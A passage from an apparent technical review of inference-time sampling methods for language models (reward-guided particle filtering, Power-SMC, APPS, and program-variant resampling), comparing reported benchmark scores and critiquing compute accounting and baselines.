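| GRPO training on mathematics | 74.0 / 56.1 | 78.5 / 53.7 | 49.2 / 52.4 |

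The abstract gives 78.4% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, slightly below the 79.0% in the results.

The sampler did not always beat GRPO, which was 0.3 points ahead on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The sampler also uses far more computation per problem, because it generates at least 16 answers and uses a reward throughout, while the GRPO model generates one answer without a reward. A fairer test would give the GRPO model 16 attempts and the same reward model. The HumanEval comparison is between a model trained on mathematics and a sampler that can run tests on its code.

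Those tests make the HumanEval score hard to interpret. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues score the final programs on the official tests but do not say whether the reward used different ones. If the tests were the same, 87.8% is the share of problems for which the search found a program that passed tests it could run while searching. That figure is useful to a developer with a complete test suite, but it does not show how often the model writes correct code when the tests are hidden.

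The full method adds both look-ahead and revision to plain SMC, so its gain could come from either or both. It also uses more computation. Each low-scoring duplicate that the sampler revises goes through two rounds. In each round, the sampler writes a new block and runs two rollouts from the old version and two from the new. Even if each rollout is only one block long, revising a duplicate takes ten blocks of generation, while extending a particle normally takes one.

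An experiment on 82 of the HumanEval tasks accounts for this extra computation by comparing methods at equal numbers of tokens. The full method kept improving and reached 94% (77 tasks) at about 144,000 tokens per task, while plain SMC with the same reward stopped improving at 73% (60 tasks). The full method therefore does better for the same number of tokens, although the token count leaves out its extra test runs.

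Best-of-N also stopped at 73%, which is surprising because it ranked programs by the model's own probability and never used the tests. Plain SMC did use the tests, but with no visible benefit on these tasks. The comparison lacks a baseline that samples programs independently and filters them with the tests. If a program takes 300 tokens, 144,000 tokens are enough for 480 programs. On a task the model solves once in a hundred attempts, the probability that at least one of them would pass is 99%.

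### Power sampling without a reward

Power sampling needs no tests or reward model, because it favours whole answers that already have high probability under the model. Karan and Du sampled from the power distribution by repeatedly revising a complete answer, which is slow because each revision must wait for the previous one. Azizi and colleagues replaced this with Power-SMC, which extends many particles in parallel.

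Nguyen and colleagues call their particle version Auxiliary Particle Power Sampling (APPS). It writes a block for every particle, updates the weights to match the power distribution, and uses short rollouts to help decide which prefixes to keep. This lets it keep a correct but initially improbable approach if the continuations look promising. The number of particles sets the amount of computation, and Nguyen and colleagues say it also makes peak memory use predictable.

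In their tests of resampling methods, Ahmadi and colleagues compared Power-SMC with a single ordinary sample. They left APPS out, along with other methods that had no public code or results only under different sampling settings. Power-SMC used 32 particles and α = 2, and drew its final answer by weight:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, one sample | Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC | Qwen3-4B, one sample | Qwen3-4B, Power-SMC |
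|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 | 79.0 |
| GSM8K | 82.2 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 90.1 |
| AIME 2022–2024 | 1.1 | 10.4 | 18.9 | 15.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.3 | 29.3 | 39.9 | 29.8 |
| HumanEval | 28.0 | 73.2 | 63.4 | 71.3 |

Power-SMC raised the older model's scores on four benchmarks and lowered those of the newer model, Qwen3-4B, on four. Qwen3-4B has probably had enough post-training that its ordinary samples already favour the answers sharpening would find. Voting among distinct solutions, combined with Chopthin resampling, brought its MATH500 score back up to 81.8%, which is no better than the score from one ordinary sample.

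Part of the gain with Qwen2.5-7B came from lowering the temperature to 0.5, which requires no extra computation. This alone raised the MATH500 score with a single answer per problem from 50.8% to 61.2%, nearly half of the total improvement.

Baseline scores also vary too much to compare methods across papers. Ahmadi and colleagues report 65.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 with one ordinary sample per problem, while Markovic-Voronov and colleagues report 49.6%. This 15-point difference is larger than most of the gains from better sampling, and probably comes from prompts, answer extraction or generation settings.

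### More programs from the same model call

After drawing each token, a language model normally discards the probabilities it computed for the other tokens. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) reuses these probabilities to make variants of a generated program without calling the model again.

In one example, the task is to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime. The model writes `return 0 + 2`, which is wrong because zero is not positive. The method keeps the model's probabilities for the position where it wrote 0 and draws another digit from them. If it draws 2, the program becomes `return 2 + 2`, which is correct. For full programs, the method redraws digits and operators this way and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

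Adding five variants to one original program raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on GSM8K from 82.7% to 84.8%. Its score on CRUXEval, which asks for an input that makes a function return a given output, rose from 57.1% to 60.6%. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained 3.6 points on GSM8K and 6.5 on CRUXEval.

New model samples helped much more than variants. With the 7-billion-parameter model, five original programs without variants scored 91.2% on GSM8K, compared with 84.8% for one original and five variants. Variants are still worthwhile when generation takes most of the time, since making them added almost nothing to the running time. From a curve fitted to the GSM8K results, Garg and colleagues estimate that adding one variant for each of 20 programs helps as much as about 8 more model samples, and adding 20 variants for each helps as much as about 39. The average benefit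 of a variant therefore falls from 0.4 of a new sample to 0.1.

These figures depend on having a verifier that can pick out a correct candidate and on each run taking little compute. Testing an original and five variants takes six runs instead of one, so the method would save little on agent workflows, where each run covers a whole validation set.

The variants do not follow the model's distribution, because later tokens stay fixed when an earlier one changes. Suppose the model writes either 2 or 3 as the number of groups, with equal probability, and always repeats the same number in a later line. Redrawing only the first number in a program with two 2s will, half the time, produce a program with a 3 followed by a 2, which the model would never write. Garg and colleagues prove that their samples converge to the right distribution if later tokens do not depend on the redrawn ones. In real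 code they often do, so the method is better suited to finding a passing program than to estimating probabilities.

### Small models from 2024 and 2025

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The largest is Llama 3 70B, and the newest are Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, from April 2025. All are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the gains may not be the same size on those models.

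Particle filtering helped the strongest model less than the weakest. Compared with a single answer, it removed 36% of the strongest model's errors on MATH500 and 45% of the weakest model's. Its advantage over weighted best-of-N shrank more. It removed 23% and 38% of the errors left by weighted best-of-N with the two Llama models, but only about 15% with the two stronger Qwen models. Four models from two families are too few to establish a trend, and the Qwen models had specialised training in mathematics.

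The reward must also distinguish a stronger model's good attempts from its bad ones. Unit tests work equally well on code from any model, but a reward model with 7 billion parameters may be unable to score a much larger model's reasoning accurately. Resampling on its scores would then discard good prefixes along with bad ones.
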